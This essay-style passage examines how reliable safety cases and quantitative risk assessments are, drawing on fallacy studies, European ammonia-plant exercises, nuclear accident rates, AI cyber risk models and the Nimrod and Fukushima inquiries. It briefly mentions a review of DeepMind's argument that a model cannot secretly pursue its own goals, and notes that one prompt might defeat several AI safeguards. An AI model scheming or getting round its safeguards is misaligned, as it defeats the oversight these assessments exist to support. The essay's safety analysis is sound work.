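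Three cases are also too few to show how common unsound safety cases are. Even if Greenwell and colleagues had drawn the three at random and found them all unsound, the true share could plausibly be as low as 37%, because at that rate all three would still be unsound about one time in 20. But they chose the cases for readability, and both Eurocontrol documents were preliminary. The reviewers read only the diagrams in those two, so the accompanying text may contain some of the support they found missing. They also set out to test whether fallacies were common and then judged their own findings, so they may have counted fallacies too readily. But they were outsiders to aviation and geology, so they would have missed many errors of fact.

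A flawed argument may still have a true conclusion, as with the particle colliders. A contributor to *Contextualizing & Confirmation Bias* (2014), a discussion on a mailing list for safety engineers, noted that some systems turn out to be acceptably safe even though the argument for them was "full of holes".

### How many fallacies the reviewers missed

Greenwell and colleagues used two reviewers to find more fallacies and didn't plan to test whether they would agree, but their figures can still give a rough estimate of how many fallacies both reviewers missed. The estimate uses capture–recapture, a method ecologists use to work out how many fish live in a lake. They catch some fish, mark and release them, then check what share of a second catch is marked.

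In the separation case, reviewer A had already found 4 of the 18 fallacies that reviewer B found, or 22%. If A found the same share of all the fallacies in the case, then A's 15 are 22% of the total:

15 × 18 / 4 = 67.5

The estimated total would be about 68 fallacies, of which the two reviewers together found 29. Greenwell and colleagues' paper does not include this calculation, and the estimate is probably too high because of how the reviewers treated one inference that the case uses repeatedly. Reviewer B marked it all 15 times, while A marked it four times and then ignored it. If A had kept marking it, A would have had 26 marks, 15 of them shared with B, and the estimate would drop to 26 × 18 / 15, or about 31.

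An estimate of 31 fallacies suggests that the reviewers found nearly everything, but it is also misleading, because the 15 matches are all the same inference, counted 15 times. Without that inference, A found 11 fallacies and B found 3, with none in common. For instance, each reviewer marked two passages for ambiguous language, but they marked different passages. With no matches, the formula would divide by zero, so it gives no estimate. We can therefore learn very little from the separation case about how many fallacies both reviewers missed. The airspace study gives a more sensible estimate of 10 × 8 / 4 = 20 fallacies, of which the reviewers found 14.

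The method also assumes that all fallacies are equally easy to find and that the reviewers' chances of finding them are independent. The estimate will be too low if some fallacies are more obvious than others, because both reviewers will tend to find the same ones, and too high if the reviewers are good at spotting different kinds. Greenwell and colleagues suggest that reviewer A found a wider variety of fallacies because A had more experience with logic.

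The reviewers' disagreement matters more than any of these estimates. If the repeated inference counts once, they found 15 problems in the separation case, of which B found only 4. B also found nothing wrong with the waste case. One reviewer finding no errors in a safety argument is therefore weak evidence that it has none, even when the reviewer understands fallacies and has read every page.

### The taxonomy of 33 fallacies

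To help reviewers, Greenwell and colleagues drew up a list of fallacies to look for. They started from five general lists, which had between 32 and 107 entries each. They removed emotional appeals and deliberate deception, which they assumed safety cases do not contain. They also removed errors of formal deduction, because a computer can check a purely deductive argument. After they had merged near-duplicates and dropped others that seemed unlikely to occur, 33 fallacies remained, in eight groups:

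| Group | Fallacies | What goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Circular reasoning | 2 | The argument uses its claim as a premise, or defines a term so that the claim is trivially true |
| Diversionary arguments | 2 | Irrelevant material distracts the reader from a weakly supported claim |
| Fallacious appeals | 6 | The argument relies on irrelevant authorities, ideas or comparisons |
| Mathematical fallacies | 5 | The argument misuses probability or statistics, for example by relying on an unrepresentative sample |
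| Unsupported assertions | 3 | The argument gives no evidence for a claim |
| Anecdotal arguments | 5 | The claim holds in some circumstances, but the argument does not show that it holds in general |
| Omission of key evidence | 5 | An otherwise complete argument lacks something it needs |
| Linguistic fallacies | 5 | Vague or ambiguous wording leads the reader to an unwarranted conclusion |

The taxonomy groups fallacies by the kind of argument they appear in, so someone reviewing a statistical argument can go straight to the five mathematical fallacies. Earlier lists grouped fallacies by how they undermine an argument, which a reviewer has to work out before looking anything up. Greenwell and colleagues planned controlled trials with students and engineers to test whether the list improves reviews. In an earlier technical report with the same title, Greenwell, Holloway and Knight (2005)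 had demonstrated the taxonomy only on the three safety cases in the study.

Deciding whether an argument commits a fallacy on the list takes judgement. One entry, "arguing from ignorance", means treating a lack of evidence against a claim as evidence for it. Greenwell and colleagues give the example of arguing in a safety case that every credible hazard has been identified because no evidence exists of any others. The same reasoning is acceptable if the author cites a sufficiently exhaustive search that found none. An inability argument for an AI model has this form. Whether it commits the fallacy depends on how thorough the elicitation was, and a reviewer who knows logic but not AI testing can't judge that.

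The list also leaves out "wishful thinking", believing a claim because one wants it to be true, since hardly anyone would give that as a reason in a safety case. But the wish could still influence which evidence an author looks for.

### Later counts

There has been little follow-up. *A Taxonomy of Real-World Defeaters in Safety Assurance Cases* (2025) reports a search of literature from 2004 to 2024 for published safety arguments and the doubts, or defeaters, that people had raised about them. The search found six arguments from ten papers, including some that the researchers had written themselves for small drones. They sorted the defeaters into seven broad categories. Their collection can't give an error rate because they kept only papers that discussed defeaters, which excluded any safety case that nobody had criticised in print.

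The shortage is partly due to companies rarely publishing their safety cases. *Safety Cases: An Impending Crisis?* (Habli, Alexander and Hawkins) lists this among the obstacles to research, along with researchers' inability to share data and a lack of funding.

*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026), by Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, reports a review of Google DeepMind's argument that one of its AI models could not cause severe harm by secretly pursuing its own goals. Six people spent about four person-months on the review. Two of them checked the logic of the whole argument and listed 20 defeaters, 10 of which Google DeepMind had already noted. Some of the 20 concern the tests rather than the reasoning, so this count isn't comparable with the 29 fallacies in the separation case.

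The two reviewers each took a different branch of the argument and then criticised the other's work. This covers a long document efficiently, but it leaves no overlap from which to estimate how many defeaters they missed. If both had searched the same branch before comparing notes, they could have made that estimate with little extra work. Experience again made a difference, as the team members who knew more about AI, its evaluation and safety assurance identified more of the problems on a first reading.

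### Leveson's criticism

Reviewers can check the reasoning in a safety case, but they can't easily check for evidence that its authors never looked for. Nancy Leveson's main criticism concerns this missing evidence. Other writers trace the criticism to her 2011 working paper, *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation*. She warned of confirmation bias, the tendency to seek out and favour evidence for what one already believes. Engineers asked to show that a system is safe will tend to collect evidence that it is.

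The bias may also spread to the regulator. In a 2014 mailing-list discussion, the safety researcher Andrew Rae summarised Leveson's view: regulators should act as adversaries, but they fall into the mindset of the people presenting the evidence. Another complaint is that writing the argument takes effort away from safety itself. MIT Energy Initiative's *Risk management in the oil and gas industry* describes a "Paperwork Culture" in which employees write elaborate arguments that a system is safe but do little to make it so. The official review of the 2006 loss of a British Nimrod aircraft criticised the aircraft's safety case in similar terms.

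Advocates of safety cases accept part of this. Habli and colleagues, who research safety cases at the University of York, consider the risk of confirmation bias credible but reject other criticisms as based on false premises, such as the idea that engineers write a safety case only at the end of development. That reply works for the older industries but less well for AI, because AI developers mostly make their argument after training the model, as Feakins and colleagues complain. *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (2025) treats Leveson's points as criticisms of how people use safety cases in practice. *How Do Practitioners Perceive Assurance Cases in Safety-Critical Software Systems?* (2018) lists confirmation bias alongside other published complaints, such as a lack of guidance on how to build an effective argument.

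Rushby also calls the concern legitimate, but argues that critics need a positive case to attack. The most telling objections are about how the system achieves safety, and critics can't formulate them without a detailed account of how it is supposed to work. He adds that motivated outsiders are good at criticising other people's arguments, which suggests that the developer should write the case and someone else should challenge it. This seems the best reply to Leveson, provided that the outsider sees enough of the evidence, because someone who reads only the finished argument will struggle to notice what was left out.

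Others doubt that safety cases cause more bias than the alternatives. In the thread *NYTimes: The Next Accident Awaits* (2014), Ladkin asked why the engineers who assess civil aircraft don't suffer badly from confirmation bias, if it is such a problem. The question is fair, because a manufacturer that follows a prescriptive standard also wants a favourable answer. A contributor to *Contextualizing & Confirmation Bias* knew companies that had presented the same case for the same equipment under both safety-case and prescriptive regimes, and saw no systematic difference in how assessors treated it. These are personal impressions, though, and biased assessors might not notice their own bias.

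### Evidence on confirmation bias

There is very little experimental evidence on either side. *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments* (Hobbs, 2015) describes an experiment on whether the notation engineers use to draw a safety case changes the structure of the argument. Hobbs later cited it as "some evidence" that Goal Structuring Notation leads to confirmation bias. Because the experiment is about the choice of notation, even a clear result wouldn't show whether a regulator should require safety cases or compliance with a standard.

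The most informative evidence comes from BlackBerry QNX, which makes an operating system used in safety-critical products. *Experience with Assurance Case Preparation* (Hobbs, 2019) reports that the company prepared six safety cases for this product between 2010 and 2016, all of which satisfied the auditors. For the 2018 certification, the company asked its engineers to argue that the product was unsafe, and then tried to eliminate each doubt. This process uncovered more than 20 problems that the earlier safety cases had missed. Some were trivial, but others took longer to fix and led the company to submit 13 formal requests to the certification body. In each request, the company admitted a departure from the standard and set out a plan to correct it.

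QNX required programmers to publish the results of an automated code check whenever they submitted a change for review. In earlier years the company had asked whether they followed this rule. The programmers said yes, and an audit of randomly chosen reviews supported this. When the company later asked instead whether they could think of any time someone had not followed the rule, some said that people did not always repeat the check after revising their code. They had worried about this for some time but had never had a good chance to mention it.

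None of the 33 fallacies would have helped a reviewer find this problem, because the argument was reasonable. The evidence appeared to support it but was wrong. Another doubt was whether the faults that QNX deliberately introduces into its software during tests resembled the random errors that occur in real use. The engineers could not show that they did, and the company began making the tests more realistic.

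QNX's experience supports Leveson's claim that people who set out to show that a product is safe overlook problems, but the evidence is the company's own before-and-after account, with no comparison group. A seventh examination of the same product might have found new problems whatever questions the company asked, and Hobbs acknowledges that ordinary audits could have found every example he describes. The 2018 document was still a safety case, so the results support changing how engineers prepare safety cases more than they support abandoning them.

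Habli and colleagues say that the main study of whether safety cases work, by Rinehart and colleagues, relied on a literature review and interviews with practitioners. Engineers who believe in safety cases may sincerely report that the cases help, so interviews are a poor way to detect the bias Leveson describes.

Habli and colleagues outline a study comparing three ways to assure aircraft software: a structured safety case, a detailed log of hazards, and the documents that DO-178C requires. Researchers would first use surveys, interviews and observation to see which approach gave engineers the best understanding of how software failures contribute to hazards. They would then count safety events caused by the software over five years of operation. They would also need to include different kinds of system, because a detailed argument might add little for a familiar braking system but a great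 deal for software that steers an unmanned aircraft on the ground. Habli and colleagues expect the study to be expensive and are unsure whether industry would fund it.

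## How far risk estimates differ when several teams assess the same plant

Many safety cases depend on a numerical estimate of risk, which is the claimed risk in Ord and colleagues' formula. In older industries, it usually comes from a quantitative risk assessment, which models how accidents could happen and estimates how likely or how harmful they are. Disasters are too rare for anyone to check the estimate by counting them, but researchers can compare estimates from several teams assessing the same plant. When European researchers did this, the teams' estimates for the same accident often differed by a factor of more than a thousand.

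### From a fault tree to a risk estimate

*Fixing the Cracks in the Crystal Ball* (Rae, Alexander and McDermid, 2014) lists eight activities in a typical risk assessment. Analysts assemble people and tools, set the scope, identify dangerous outcomes, model how each could happen, estimate the risk, judge whether it is acceptable, plan what to do about it and report the results.

The model is often a fault tree. It starts from the accident at the top and works down to the failures that could cause it. An AND joins failures that must all happen, and an OR joins failures of which one is enough. Suppose, with invented numbers, that trucks deliver ammonia to a storage plant. A large leak happens if the hose breaks AND the emergency valve fails to close, OR if the truck's tank ruptures. The hose breaks with a probability of 1 in 1,000 per year, the valve fails 1 in 100 times it is needed, and the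 tank ruptures with a probability of one in a million per year. The chance of a large leak in a year is then:

(0.001 × 0.01) + 0.000001 = 0.000011

That is about 1 in 90,000. Adding the two branches is accurate enough when the probabilities are this small. The analyst still has to estimate how much gas would escape, where the wind would carry it and how many people it would kill.

Multiplying the hose and valve figures assumes that the two fail independently. If a driver pulls away with the hose attached, the same jolt could break the hose and damage the valve. If the valve therefore fails in 1 of 10 hose breaks instead of 1 in 100, the tree's total rises about ninefold. In Rae and colleagues' experience, the most common flaw in probability calculations is mishandling dependence between events. The most extreme estimate they have seen gave a mechanical containment system a failure probability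 of 1 in 10<sup>72</sup>. The analysts had assumed that its twelve restraining bolts would fail independently, which gives that figure if each bolt has a one-in-a-million chance of failing.

### Why disagreement counts against accuracy

If a plant's estimated accident rate is 1 in a million per year, forty years without an accident are almost no evidence that the estimate is right. A plant with a true rate of 1 in 10,000 per year would also have a 99.6% chance of running that long without an accident.

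Rae and colleagues therefore test whether methods are reliable, meaning that different people who apply a method to the same system get similar results. This is a weaker test than accuracy, because a method must be reliable to be accurate, but teams that agree could all share a mistake. Large disagreement does show that some of them are wrong. If the highest and lowest estimates differ by a factor of 10,000, at least one of them must be wrong by a factor of 100 or more, whatever the true value is.

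An error in a risk estimate is more likely to change a decision when the estimate is close to the limit. If an aircraft system may have at most one dangerous fault per million flight hours, and analysts estimate 0.8, the system breaks the limit if the true rate is more than 25% higher than the estimate. In a large American study of five nuclear plants, the estimated probability of early deaths for two of the reactors was a tenth of the target, so the true probability could be almost ten times the estimate and still meet the target.

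### The European exercises

The first exercise on chemical plants, which Amendola and colleagues reported in 1992, concerned an ammonia store. According to CORDIS, the European Commission's database of research projects, the exercise was meant to compare methods, models, data and procedures, and to find the size and sources of the uncertainties. One participant, the consultancy Technica, planned to analyse the site twice, once quickly with its software's default settings and once in detail.

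The second exercise, ASSURANCE, ran from 1998 to 2001 and also used an ammonia store. *Assessment of Uncertainties in Risk Analysis of Chemical Establishments* (Lauridsen, Kozine and colleagues, 2002) describes how seven teams analysed it. The teams came from experienced regulators, consultancies, research institutes and a university, including Britain's HSE and the consultancy Det Norske Veritas. All the teams received the same documents, could visit the site once and could ask its staff questions. Each team assessed the plant with its own methods, but all had to include the same eleven accidents.

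Six teams estimated how often each accident would happen. Lauridsen and colleagues then identified why the estimates differed and asked the teams to recalculate with some shared assumptions, such as the length of each pipe and the number of deliveries per year.

| Accident | Highest estimate divided by lowest, first round | After common assumptions |
|---|---|---|
| Rupture of a 10-inch ammonia pipe | 20,000 | 6 |
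| Rupture of a 4-inch pipe from a pressurised tank | 6,800 | 44 |
| Failure of the ship unloading arm | 1,400 | 615 |
| Failure of the truck unloading arm | 25,000 | 14,000 |
| Rupture of a truck's tank | 150 | 3,100 |

Much of the first-round disagreement about pipes had mundane causes. One team counted 10 metres of a certain pipe and another counted 1,000. One team assumed that the 10-inch pipe was used for 8,000 hours per year and another assumed 20. Lauridsen and colleagues reasonably regard some of this as a shortcoming of the exercise, because analysts working for a real operator could have asked the staff. Other causes would also arise in ordinary practice. Teams used different databases of equipment failures, took different numbers from the same database, or disagreed about which causes of failure to include.

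One team divided failure of the truck unloading arm into four events: the arm breaks, the truck moves by accident, a flange is defective, or somebody connects the flanges badly. The team found general failure data only for the first event and had to guess figures for the other three. Those guesses made up most of the total and made the team's estimate several hundred times higher than any other. The other five estimates were closer together partly because those teams had not tried to quantify the same events, so their agreement doesn't show that they were right.

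Lauridsen and colleagues write that the common assumptions reduced the range of estimates to a factor of 10 to 100 for everything except the truck arm. But their figures show that the ruptured truck tank was also an exception. One team's estimate for it rose more than 600-fold between the rounds, and the gap between the teams grew.

Estimates of the consequences varied too. When asked about a "catastrophic rupture" of the large refrigerated tank, some teams assumed that the tank vanished and released everything at once. Others assumed that the outer concrete wall would hold the liquid, and one assumed that 40% of the roof would break. For a spill from a ship, estimates of how much ammonia would evaporate from the water ranged from 8% to 60%. Estimates of the distance at which the gas could kill 1% of people in calm weather ranged from 65 metres to 10 kilometres. Lauridsen and colleagues attribute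 this to a real gap in knowledge, whereas the tank results mostly reflect an ambiguous phrase.

The differences were smaller in the results a town planner would use to decide where to allow housing. Five teams produced comparable maps of the area where a resident's annual risk of death was at least 1 in 100,000, and the average radius of that area ranged from 125 to 1,310 metres. For a risk of 1 in a million, the range was only 820 to 1,676 metres. Large errors in frequency can have a modest effect on distance, because gas thins out as it spreads. But estimates of how many people a single accident would affect, at a frequency of 1 in 100,000 per year, still ranged from 20 to 2,000. All of these estimates exceeded the Dutch limit of 10, so the teams would have agreed that the plant was unacceptable, but only because the organisers had invented an unusually dense population around it.

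### When reviewers disagree about one analysis

In the third exercise, participants judged an existing risk assessment instead of writing their own. In *Benchmark Exercise in Quantitative Area Risk Assessment*, Fabbri, Jirsa and Contini (2007) gave regulators and risk experts from Central and Eastern Europe and Cyprus an assessment of a food-processing plant that stored sulphur dioxide and ethanol. The organisers had altered some of the data to disguise the real plant. The participants acted as inspectors and could replace any frequency they thought inappropriate.

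One accident was the rupture of a rail wagon holding 54 tonnes of sulphur dioxide while workers were changing wagons. The original assessment estimated its frequency at one in ten billion per year. Four reviewers chose values between one in 100 million and one in 10,000. The highest is a million times the original, and the reviewers differed from one another by a factor of up to 10,000. For a similar rupture caused by a collision with another wagon, they agreed more closely, on a frequency about 100 times the original.

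The consultant who had supplied the original frequencies objected that some of the reviewers' values were unrealistic and unsupported by any existing data. Fabbri and colleagues report that the participants partly accepted this, and that regulators lacked access to reliable failure data. Neither side could settle the matter with evidence. An outside reviewer of an AI safety case may likewise see that a probability is poorly supported but have no better one to offer.

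The reviewers also focused on the wrong inputs. They discussed frequencies at length, although for most accidents the formula relating gas dose to deaths affected the result more. Hardly anyone questioned the assumption that workers would stop a leaking flange within 20 minutes. When the organisers tried 40, 60 and 120 minutes, the risk rose substantially, and an accident that had seemed confined to the site could have threatened people outside it.

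Rae and colleagues conclude from the three exercises that estimates for the same event commonly differ by more than three orders of magnitude, and by as many as six. They call this strong evidence that quantitative risk assessment is unreliable and therefore inaccurate. The conclusion is fair for the practice as a whole, but the teams chose their own methods, so we can't tell from the exercises how much two teams would differ if both followed the same detailed procedure. The reported differences are also between the highest and lowest of several estimates, which are usually further apart than two typical ones. Still, a regulator normally receives a single assessment and can't tell whether it came from the most optimistic team.

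### Evidence from nuclear power

Nuclear engineers have more directly tested one part of their risk assessments, human reliability analysis, which estimates the chance that operators will do the wrong thing or fail to act in time. Researchers can compare these predictions with behaviour because operators make mistakes in simulators much more often than reactors melt down. In an international study at the Halden research simulator in Norway, 13 teams of analysts predicted how 14 crews would handle emergencies such as a burst tube in a steam generator. For some actions, the teams' failure probabilities differed by more than a factor of ten. In a later American study, more than one team applied each method, and teams using the same method still reached different answers. This weakens the argument that the chemical teams disagreed because they had chosen their own methods.

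These studies are better at testing whether analysts understand what makes a task difficult than at testing small probabilities. If all 14 crews succeed at a task, the true chance of failure could still be as high as 19%, because at that rate all 14 would succeed about one time in 20.

For whole reactors, analysts can compare predicted and observed rates of core damage, in which the nuclear fuel overheats and melts. A landmark American assessment in 1975 estimated about one core melt per 20,000 reactor-years (a reactor-year is one reactor operating for one year). The world's power reactors have since run for roughly 20,000 reactor-years, and five cores have melted at large plants: one at Three Mile Island, one at Chernobyl and three at Fukushima. That is one per 4,000 reactor-years, five times the predicted rate.

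The result depends on what one counts:

| Accidents counted | Reactor-years (rounded) | Observed rate |
|---|---|---|
| Five melted cores at large plants | 20,000 | 1 in 4,000 |
| The same, with Fukushima as one accident | 20,000 | 1 in 6,700 |
| The five, plus four partial melts at older or experimental reactors | 20,000 | 1 in 2,200 |
| Three Mile Island alone, among American reactors | 5,000 | 1 in 5,000 |

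It makes sense to count Fukushima once when estimating how often accidents happen, because one tsunami, higher than the plant was designed for, disabled all three reactors. An estimate of how often individual reactors melt down would count it three times. Critics of the worldwide figure can also point out that the 1975 assessment examined two American plants and did not predict the risk of a Soviet design like Chernobyl's.

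The American record is the fairest comparison, but it provides almost no information about whether the estimate was right. At the predicted rate, 5,000 reactor-years would produce an average of 0.25 core melts, with a 22% chance of at least one, so a single accident is only weak evidence that the estimate was too low. The estimated risks for newer reactors are much smaller and will take far longer to test. The worldwide figures suggest that risk was underestimated by a factor of about three to nine. That is a serious error, but it is much smaller than the differences between teams in the chemical exercises. Overall estimates for a heavily studied type of machine may well be more accurate than estimates for one valve or loading arm at a plant that few people have examined.

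### Does the analysis help even if the total is wrong?

Many defenders of quantitative risk assessment do not rely on the final number. Rae and colleagues cite a 2004 defence by George Apostolakis, who set aside the total risk and argued that the work of quantifying makes systems safer. He said it helps engineers decide which accidents to address first, gives people with different interests something definite to discuss, combines knowledge from several disciplines and shows where more research would help. On this view, seven different answers for one ammonia store might even be an advantage, since each team could notice something the others missed.

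In the first round of ASSURANCE, all six teams that estimated frequencies placed the ruptured truck tank among the least likely accidents, and four of them ranked the ship unloading arm first. An operator would have received similar advice from most of them on where to spend a limited budget. Fabbri and colleagues' reviewers also agreed with the original assessment about which two accidents contributed most to the risk.

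The seventh ASSURANCE team ranked accidents by likelihood without numerical estimates of their frequency. Instead, it counted how many independent failures had to coincide before each accident could happen. Its ranking put the truck tank among the most likely accidents and the ship arm among the least likely, nearly the reverse of the other teams' order. The team did not consider how strong each barrier was. An AI developer who lists four safeguards against misuse risks making the same mistake if one prompt can defeat all four.

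Rankings can also change with the assumptions. The team whose estimate for the truck tank rose so sharply had first ranked it the least likely of the eleven accidents, but after the recalculation it was the fourth most likely. No ranking can include a hazard that nobody has identified. Rae and colleagues cite a report that, in the few cases where analysts could compare an estimate with an accident, the assessment had not quantified the cause.

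Rae and colleagues consider Apostolakis's defence plausible but untested. Practitioners believe that quantification helps them, but nobody has compared their results with those of similar engineers who spent the same effort on other safety work. Without that comparison, the benefit could come from having skilled people think about the plant for several months, whether or not they calculate anything. Rae and colleagues suggest counting the distinct chains of causes that each method uncovers, which would at least measure something other than satisfaction. They add that an assessment that is only somewhat useful is hard to justify, because it is expensive and could displace better work.

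The defence also has limited value for a safety case, because it gives engineers a reason to carry out the analysis without giving a regulator any reason to believe the result. A claim that annual risk stays below a numerical limit, like the one in Buhl and colleagues' sketch, depends on the total risk estimate being right.

### Telling a good assessment from a bad one

Apostolakis and other defenders blame many failures on poor practice and recommend expert review. To help reviewers know what to look for, Rae and colleagues collected 78 flaws from published criticism, reviews of real assessments and their own experience. They arranged these in a maturity model, a scale on which an assessment reaches a level only if it has none of the flaws listed for lower levels.

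| Level | What it means | Typical flaws |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Unrepeatable | Readers cannot reconstruct what the analysts did | No stated scope; missing sources; unclear methods |
| 2. Invalid | Errors in the analysis swamp the risk it is meant to measure | Ignoring software or human error; modelling the wrong version of the system; overrating safeguards |
| 3. Valid but inaccurate | Errors distort the result but probably do not dominate it | False independence; weak use of expert opinion; no allowance for doubt about the model |
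| 4. Accurate but challengeable | Competent experts can still disagree, because the science is unsettled | Disputed data; assumptions that nobody can yet confirm or reject |

Above these is an ideal level that no assessment can reach.

A reviewer can use the order to decide where to start. There is little point in arguing about a probability distribution if the report does not identify the system it describes. In one assessment that Rae and colleagues reviewed, one section accepted a hazard because of a safeguard that, according to another section, the engineers had abandoned. Results that just meet a target are also suspect, because analysts may have adjusted uncertain inputs until the total was acceptable.

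Rae and colleagues checked the list against nine published peer reviews, on subjects from reactors and the space shuttle to gluten in food. Each flaw appeared in at least one review, except for two that Rae and colleagues had seen themselves. This shows that the flaws are real, but is weaker evidence that the list is complete, since they added a new entry whenever a source described a flaw they had not included. A mistake that reviewers never notice would be missing from both the reviews and the list. The levels also rest on their judgement, and they call the model a hypothesis. In the gluten review, one expert found mostly Level 1 flaws and another found mostly Level 4 flaws in the same document, so the scale doesn't remove the kind of disagreement between reviewers that Greenwell and colleagues found over fallacies.

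By this standard, an AI safety case that leaves out how hard the testers tried to elicit dangerous behaviour would stay at Level 1, even if its statistics were careful. A complete and honest case might still have trouble passing Level 2, because Level 2 flaws include using a model outside the range where it is known to work, and predicting harm from test scores does this.

### Quantitative risk models for AI

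Researchers have begun to build such assessments for AI anyway. In late 2025 the non-profit SaferAI published nine models of AI-assisted cyberattacks. Each model divides an attack into steps and estimates how AI changes the number of attackers, how often they attack, how likely they are to succeed and how much damage they do. A simulation then draws random values from the estimated ranges many thousands of times to produce a range for the total harm.

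An ammonia plant's analysts can look up how often pipes break, even if they argue about which database to trust. No comparable record exists for attacks that use a newly trained model, so SaferAI asked experts to judge what a given score on hacking benchmarks would mean for each part of an attack. It used the Delphi method, in which experts answer separately, see the group's answers and reasons, and may then revise their own. It also had language models simulate experts, which makes it easy to produce many more estimates.

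Most of the model is therefore like the truck unloading arm, where the team's guesses outweighed its data. Disagreements about individual quantities also multiply. If two experts differ by a factor of ten on each of the four quantities, always in the same direction, their estimates of total harm differ by a factor of 10,000.

The spread of answers within one such study probably understates the uncertainty, because all the experts fill in the same model. In ASSURANCE, much of the disagreement came from earlier choices, such as what counted as a rupture and which causes to include, and a shared model fixes these choices before anyone gives a number. Discussion may then increase agreement among the experts without making their estimates more accurate. Simulated experts add even less independent evidence, since copies of one language model have the same training and are likely to make the same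 mistakes. A better test would be to give several teams the same AI system and test results, and let each build its own risk model.

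## Missed hazards and wrong assumptions in the Nimrod, Fukushima and Boeing 737 MAX assessments

Disagreement between teams assessing the same plant shows that some of them are wrong, but not which mistakes would lead to a disaster. Accident inquiries can show this, because investigators read internal documents and trace a failure back to the step in the assessment that missed it. Three well-documented cases are the fire on a British Nimrod aircraft in 2006, the meltdowns at the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant in 2011 and the two crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX in 2018 and 2019. Only the Nimrod had a document called a safety case, but Boeing and Fukushima's operator also had to persuade a regulator that they had found and controlled the serious hazards. Their mistakes could also occur in a safety case.

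### Nimrod XV230

On 2 September 2006, the Royal Air Force reconnaissance aircraft Nimrod XV230 caught fire in mid-air over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. Charles Haddon-Cave, a barrister, led the official inquiry and published *The Nimrod Review* (2009). Fuel had come into contact with a very hot air pipe in a compartment beside a fuel tank. The crew could not reach the compartment, and it had no automatic fire suppression (Haddon-Cave, 2017, *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*).

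The danger had built up in three steps, which Haddon-Cave dates to about 1969, 1979 and 1989 in *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, a reprint of his executive summary. The manufacturer first fitted the hot pipe. Its successor company later connected a further cooling system to the pipe, and then installed permanent equipment for refuelling in flight. Haddon-Cave thought that fuel had most likely overflowed during refuelling. He couldn't be certain, because most of the wreckage had disappeared and a leaking pipe joint could also have supplied the fuel, but he had no doubt that the hot pipe ignited it.

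Military regulations introduced in September 2002 required a safety case for each type of aircraft. The manufacturer, BAE Systems, wrote the first two phases of the Nimrod's safety case, and the Ministry of Defence team responsible for the aircraft completed the third. QinetiQ, a defence technology company, acted as independent adviser. The work took nearly four years and cost over £400,000, according to the review, as quoted in Pennington's *Normalisation of Deviance*.

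The finished safety case amounted to a claim that engineers had identified the aircraft's serious hazards and that the remaining risks were acceptable. It listed the danger of fire at the hot pipe as Hazard H73. But BAE Systems had left 40% of the hazards "Open" and 30% "Unclassified", many of them with only a vague recommendation for further work. These percentages can't be added because the groups overlap, with H73 in both. The ministry's team, which had to decide what to do about the outstanding hazards, then rated H73 "Tolerable". According to Army Technology, the team's leader told the inquest that they had graded an explosion in that compartment "improbable" and should have graded it higher, which would have led to further action.

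These decisions reflected a widespread belief that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years. That record was weaker evidence than it seemed. The refuelling equipment had been in place for only about half of that time, so the earlier years could not show whether fuel would overflow from it. A fire also required escaped fuel to reach an exposed part of the pipe, and such a combination can remain possible for decades before it happens. People who already believed the aircraft was safe had little reason to look hard for such combinations. Human Factors 101's *A failure of leadership, culture and priorities* reports that the review called the safety case an "archaeological" exercise because it mostly documented why an old aircraft was safe.

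They could have found evidence against that belief in the aircraft's history. In November 2004, during work on the safety case, a hot-air duct ruptured on another Nimrod. Haddon-Cave thought this should have been a "wake up call". *XV230 Chapter 13* records that nobody was tracking trends in fuel leaks or analysing past duct failures. In *Leadership & Culture, Principles & Professionalism, Simplicity & Safety*, Haddon-Cave (2013) told an oil industry conference that the leaks had by then come to seem normal.

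Three organisations could have stopped the safety case. BAE Systems knew how much it had left unfinished, but at handover meetings in 2004 it gave the other two the impression that the job was complete. The ministry's team had put a relatively junior person in charge and did not read the reports carefully. QinetiQ signed off the work without reading any of the reports. Each seems to have checked less because the others were involved. A reader without deep expertise could have counted the open hazards and known that the safety case couldn't support its conclusion.

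Haddon-Cave wrote that a safety case drawn up with proper skill and care would have identified the fire risk and prevented the loss. The first claim is convincing, because H73 was already on the list. The second assumes that the ministry would have paid for a repair or grounded the aircraft while under severe pressure to cut costs. He recommended that the armed forces keep safety cases but bring the work in-house, make it more focused and call the result a "Risk Case". The Military Aviation Authority now uses the Nimrod as its main example of how safety cases go wrong.

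### Fukushima Daiichi

The Nimrod's engineers had identified the hazard that destroyed the aircraft but underrated it. Fukushima Daiichi's operator had also assessed the right hazard, a tsunami, but assumed too small a wave. The magnitude 9.0 earthquake of 11 March 2011 caused a tsunami that reached more than 15 metres above the reference sea level at the plant, according to the Japanese government's Investigation Committee. Three of the plant's six reactors were running at the time, and all three melted down.

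The Fukushima Daiichi plant was first licensed in the 1960s on the assumption that a tsunami would be about 3 metres high, based on waves that had crossed the Pacific after an earthquake in Chile. In 2002 the operator, Tepco, raised the figure to 5.7 metres using a method from the Japan Society of Civil Engineers, and later to about 6 metres. The four oldest reactors stood on ground 10 metres above the reference level, which seemed to leave a comfortable margin.

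The method relied on earthquakes that had left usable historical records, and no very large one was known to have started in the part of the ocean trench off Fukushima. The false premise was that none would, which a few centuries of records can't support when the largest earthquakes may be a thousand years apart. A stretch of fault that produces one every 1,000 years on average has about a 67% chance of producing none in any given 400 years.

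Evidence for a higher wave existed years before the accident. In July 2002 the Japanese government's earthquake research body said that a large tsunami-generating earthquake could occur anywhere along the trench, including off Fukushima. In 2008 engineers calculated for Tepco that such an earthquake could produce a wave of up to 15.7 metres at the plant. A separate calculation based on deposits left by a tsunami in the year 869 gave about 9 metres. Tepco's managers treated the first result as hypothetical and asked the civil engineers' society for further study. Tepco had not built new defences by the time of the accident.

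The plant's layout contributed to the disaster, as did the size of the wave. Most of the emergency diesel generators and the electrical switchboards were in basements, where one flood could disable them together. Afterwards, only one generator on the site could still supply power. Multiplying the failure probabilities of separate generators would have wrongly treated their failures as independent, the same mistake as multiplying the failure probabilities of the twelve bolts. Under Japanese safety guidance, designers also did not have to consider a long loss of all mains and backup power, on the grounds that power would be restored quickly.

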